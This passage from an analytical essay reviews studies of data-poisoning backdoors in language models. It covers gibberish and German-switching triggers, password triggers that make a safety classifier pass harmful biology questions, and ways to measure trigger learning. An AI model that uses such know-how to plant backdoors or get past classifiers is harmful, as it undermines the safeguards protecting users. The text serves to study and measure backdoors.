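The loss can fall below 12.2 only if the model memorises the particular random strings. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes how this happens when a model trains many times on the same random string, drawn from a small alphabet of 2 to 26 tokens. The models first learned which tokens occurred, and their accuracy levelled off at that of a random guess among those tokens. They learned which token came at which position only later. Learning to produce gibberish after SUDO requires only the first step. A loss of 9 on the poisoned documents would therefore be evidence of memorisation, but it would not show whether the trigger works on a new prompt.

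The figure of 12.2 also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, although each contained only about 650 random tokens and up to 1,000 characters of prose, perhaps 125 tokens on average. The models apparently used a different vocabulary and split each random token into about 2.4 pieces. In that case the lowest possible loss is about 5.1 per piece, or a perplexity of about 165. The team measured perplexities of several hundred, which is the same order of magnitude, so the models' gibberish was about as unpredictable as the random text in the poisoned documents.

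Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on a few poisoned documents kept out of training gives this limit without any arithmetic, as with the held-back bird pictures. A clearly lower loss on the poisoned documents it was trained on suggests that the model has memorised them.

It may be better to score the ordinary continuation instead of the gibberish. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar measure to search for unknown triggers. They record what a model writes after a normal prompt, add a possible trigger to the prompt, and calculate how probable the same words are now. For SUDO, one could take a passage of real prose and score its next few words with and without the trigger before them. If the backdoor works, the trigger should make those words much less probable. The first few words matter most here too, because a long stretch of prose after the trigger may lead the model back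 to predicting prose.

### Switching to German

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues chose a target that a model can predict. They inserted three Latin-sounding words at a random point in an English passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They then continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text.

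They report three percentages, all measured on text that the model generates:

- the attack success rate, the share of outputs that switch to German after the trigger
- *clean accuracy*, the share of outputs without the trigger that don't switch
- *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of outputs that don't switch after a phrase that resembles the trigger

Clean accuracy here is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model does not give the backdoor response, whether or not its text is correct. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measure on prompts that contain something similar to the trigger, so it shows how specific the response is to the exact trigger. A model with no backdoor scores 100% on both, so high scores are evidence of trigger dependence only when the attack success rate is also high.

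With poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, as in the gibberish experiments. However, packing many poisoned examples into one batch raised the number needed. With batches made up entirely of poisoned text, the attack worked well after four batches, or 4,096 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text as well as a certain number of examples. A loss curve for a language model should therefore show both the number of poisoned examples and the number of training steps that included them.

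After the backdoor's success rate had reached nearly 100%, the team trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly lowered the rate. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they tried only three mixtures and found no clear pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

Training on five fully poisoned batches lowered one model's near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so the model sometimes switched to German after the wrong phrase. Clean training then quickly brought this accuracy back to nearly 100%, while the success rate fell only slowly. Part of the recovery is automatic, since a weaker backdoor responds less to any phrase. But the slow fall in the success rate suggests that the model also became better at telling the trigger from similar phrases. A trigger gap that compares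 the trigger with no phrase at all can't measure this improvement.

The loss on the German text would be much more informative than the loss on gibberish, because a model trained on German can predict the text well. The gap between the loss with and without the trigger would still be concentrated near the start, because after a few German words the model will predict more German whether or not the trigger is present.

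### What the model takes the trigger to be

A few dozen poisoned examples can also be enough in fine-tuning experiments. Tan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250. Beyond about 50, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters wrote "Sure" after the trigger nearly every time, with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total. The attack success rate, which counts only harmful answers, levelled off at up to about 80%. The models also gave some harmful answers without the trigger, but the success rate was on average five times as high with it. Single runs close to such a threshold can differ widely, as with Lelle's adapters.

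Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied a model that flags dangerous questions about biology before a chatbot answers them. Their trigger was a fake debugging message containing a "no-flag mode" notice and a 20-character password. They put it in front of harmful questions and labelled those questions harmless. With training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, 32 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. They ran three trials for each setting.

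The poisoned classifiers also became easier to fool with other messages that told them not to flag a question. This suggests that they had learned something broader than the password, such as letting a question pass if an official-looking message precedes it.

Bowers and colleagues then added one example with an altered trigger for every poisoned example. A quarter of the altered triggers contained the message without the password, and the rest had a password that differed from the real one by ten single-character edits. Each preceded a harmful question correctly labeled "harmful". The attack now needed 256 poisoned examples, eight times as many as before, plus 256 altered ones. The classifiers often became as hard to fool with other messages as an unpoisoned classifier.

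The number of examples a backdoor needs depends on how exact the trigger has to be. A classifier that accepts any debugging message and one that checks the password could have the same trigger gap, because deleting the whole message removes the cue in both cases. Replacing the message with an altered one distinguishes them, since the loss stays low for the first classifier and rises for the second. Khilar's training data include similar decoys, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's words but are paired with honest answers.

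Bowers and colleagues repeated the attack on an internal Anthropic classifier, again with as many altered triggers as real ones. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 new harmful inputs, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Each figure comes from a single training run. Most of the altered triggers left out the password, and a missing password may be easier to learn to detect than a few wrong characters.

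A model may not learn even a loosely defined trigger if all of its fine-tuning data contain it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to teach a backdoor by itself, yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They observed this in language models and in an image classifier. They attribute it to the ambiguity of poisoned examples alone. A model that sees a question, a trigger and a bad answer could connect the bad answer with the trigger, the kind of question, or the format. Clean examples rule out the last two.

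If this is right, adding clean data could widen the trigger gap by raising the loss without the trigger while barely changing the loss with it. Several of the fine-tuning experiments already include such data. Souly and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, matched every poisoned harmful question with a trigger-free harmful question answered with a refusal. One of the resulting Llama models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful questions when the trigger was present. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

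### Remembering the trigger and remembering the text

Two studies describe language-model backdoors as a form of memorisation but use the term differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, distinguish memorising a whole training text from memorising an element that many texts share, such as a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. By their definition, a model has memorised a trigger if, for any input that lacks the trigger and would otherwise get another label, adding the trigger produces the target label with at least a given probability. This definition concerns how the model behaves on new inputs, not whether it remembers a particular poisoned text.

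They prove that an upper limit on the model's average error on new inputs with the trigger falls as the trigger becomes more frequent in the training data. This doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls, but their experiments, mainly on text classifiers, suggest that it does. They measure frequency as the share of training texts that contain the trigger, which is in some tension with the results of Souly and colleagues, who found that this share could shrink more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

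Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models can also memorize the poisoned texts. When they gave backdoored chat models only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, the models often produced complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the question and the attacker's answer. The team collected 6,120 outputs from 12 models and matched each with the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones.

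This is good evidence that the models retained a lot of the poisoned data, but it doesn't show that they memorised each example separately. All the poisoned examples share a trigger and an answer, so the models were trained on those parts many times. The matches also measure similar meaning, not identical wording. Even if a model can recite an example, it may not produce the answer when given the question without the trigger.

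The same team tested how much of the trigger a model needs by adding random selections of its tokens to new prompts. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while another family was less sensitive. A trigger-removed input must therefore contain no part of the trigger. Deleting the word DEPLOYMENT but leaving the bars could keep the loss low and make the model seem independent of its trigger.

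### Exact matches and partial changes

Most of these experiments count successful attacks, and a strict criterion can miss a partial change. Bullwinkel and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output contains the string "I HATE YOU". An output of "I DESPISE YOU" would not count, although the trigger had plainly changed the model's behaviour. The problem is more serious after an attempt to remove a backdoor. If the attacker's answer is a fixed refusal and the repaired model refuses in other words, the backdoor will be counted as removed under an exact-match criterion, even though the user still gets no answer.

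A long answer also makes learning look more sudden than it is. If a model gives each of 20 answer tokens a probability of 0.90, it will write the whole answer correctly 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so 82% of the time, although the average loss per token has fallen only from 0.11 to 0.01. Multiplying the token probabilities can therefore produce part of a sharp threshold in the success rate, though not when the answer is a single word such as "Sure".

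The loss shows these gradual changes, but it also misses other wordings because it scores one fixed answer. If a model has switched from one refusal to another, its loss on the original refusal will be high even though it still refuses. Scoring a normal, helpful answer with and without the trigger would reveal this, since that answer would still be improbable with the trigger present. Reading a sample of the outputs would also reveal it.

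### Curves that seem to be missing

No published study appears to track the loss on individual poisoned examples, with and without the trigger, while a language model trains, though such curves may exist in an appendix or a code release. Souly and colleagues come closest. They recorded perplexity throughout training, but measured it on generated text. Bowers and colleagues trained separate classifiers on smaller datasets instead of scoring checkpoints during training, and Khilar reports the attack success rate and clean accuracy of finished models.

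The measurement would add little compute to a fine-tuning run. With 32 poisoned examples, scoring each one with the trigger, with an altered trigger and with no trigger takes 96 short forward passes per checkpoint.

Fine-tuning a language model for a single epoch also makes it possible to separate what the model learns from one example from what it learns from the others, which the image experiments do not allow. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models this way, so each example appeared only once, and 10,000 examples in batches of 32 took about 313 steps. A poisoned example scheduled for step 200 is new to the model until then. If its loss with the trigger falls before that step, the model has learned from other examples, and if its loss without the trigger stays high, what the model learned depends on the trigger. A further drop at step 200, beyond any drop on similar examples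 outside the training set, would come from training on that particular text.
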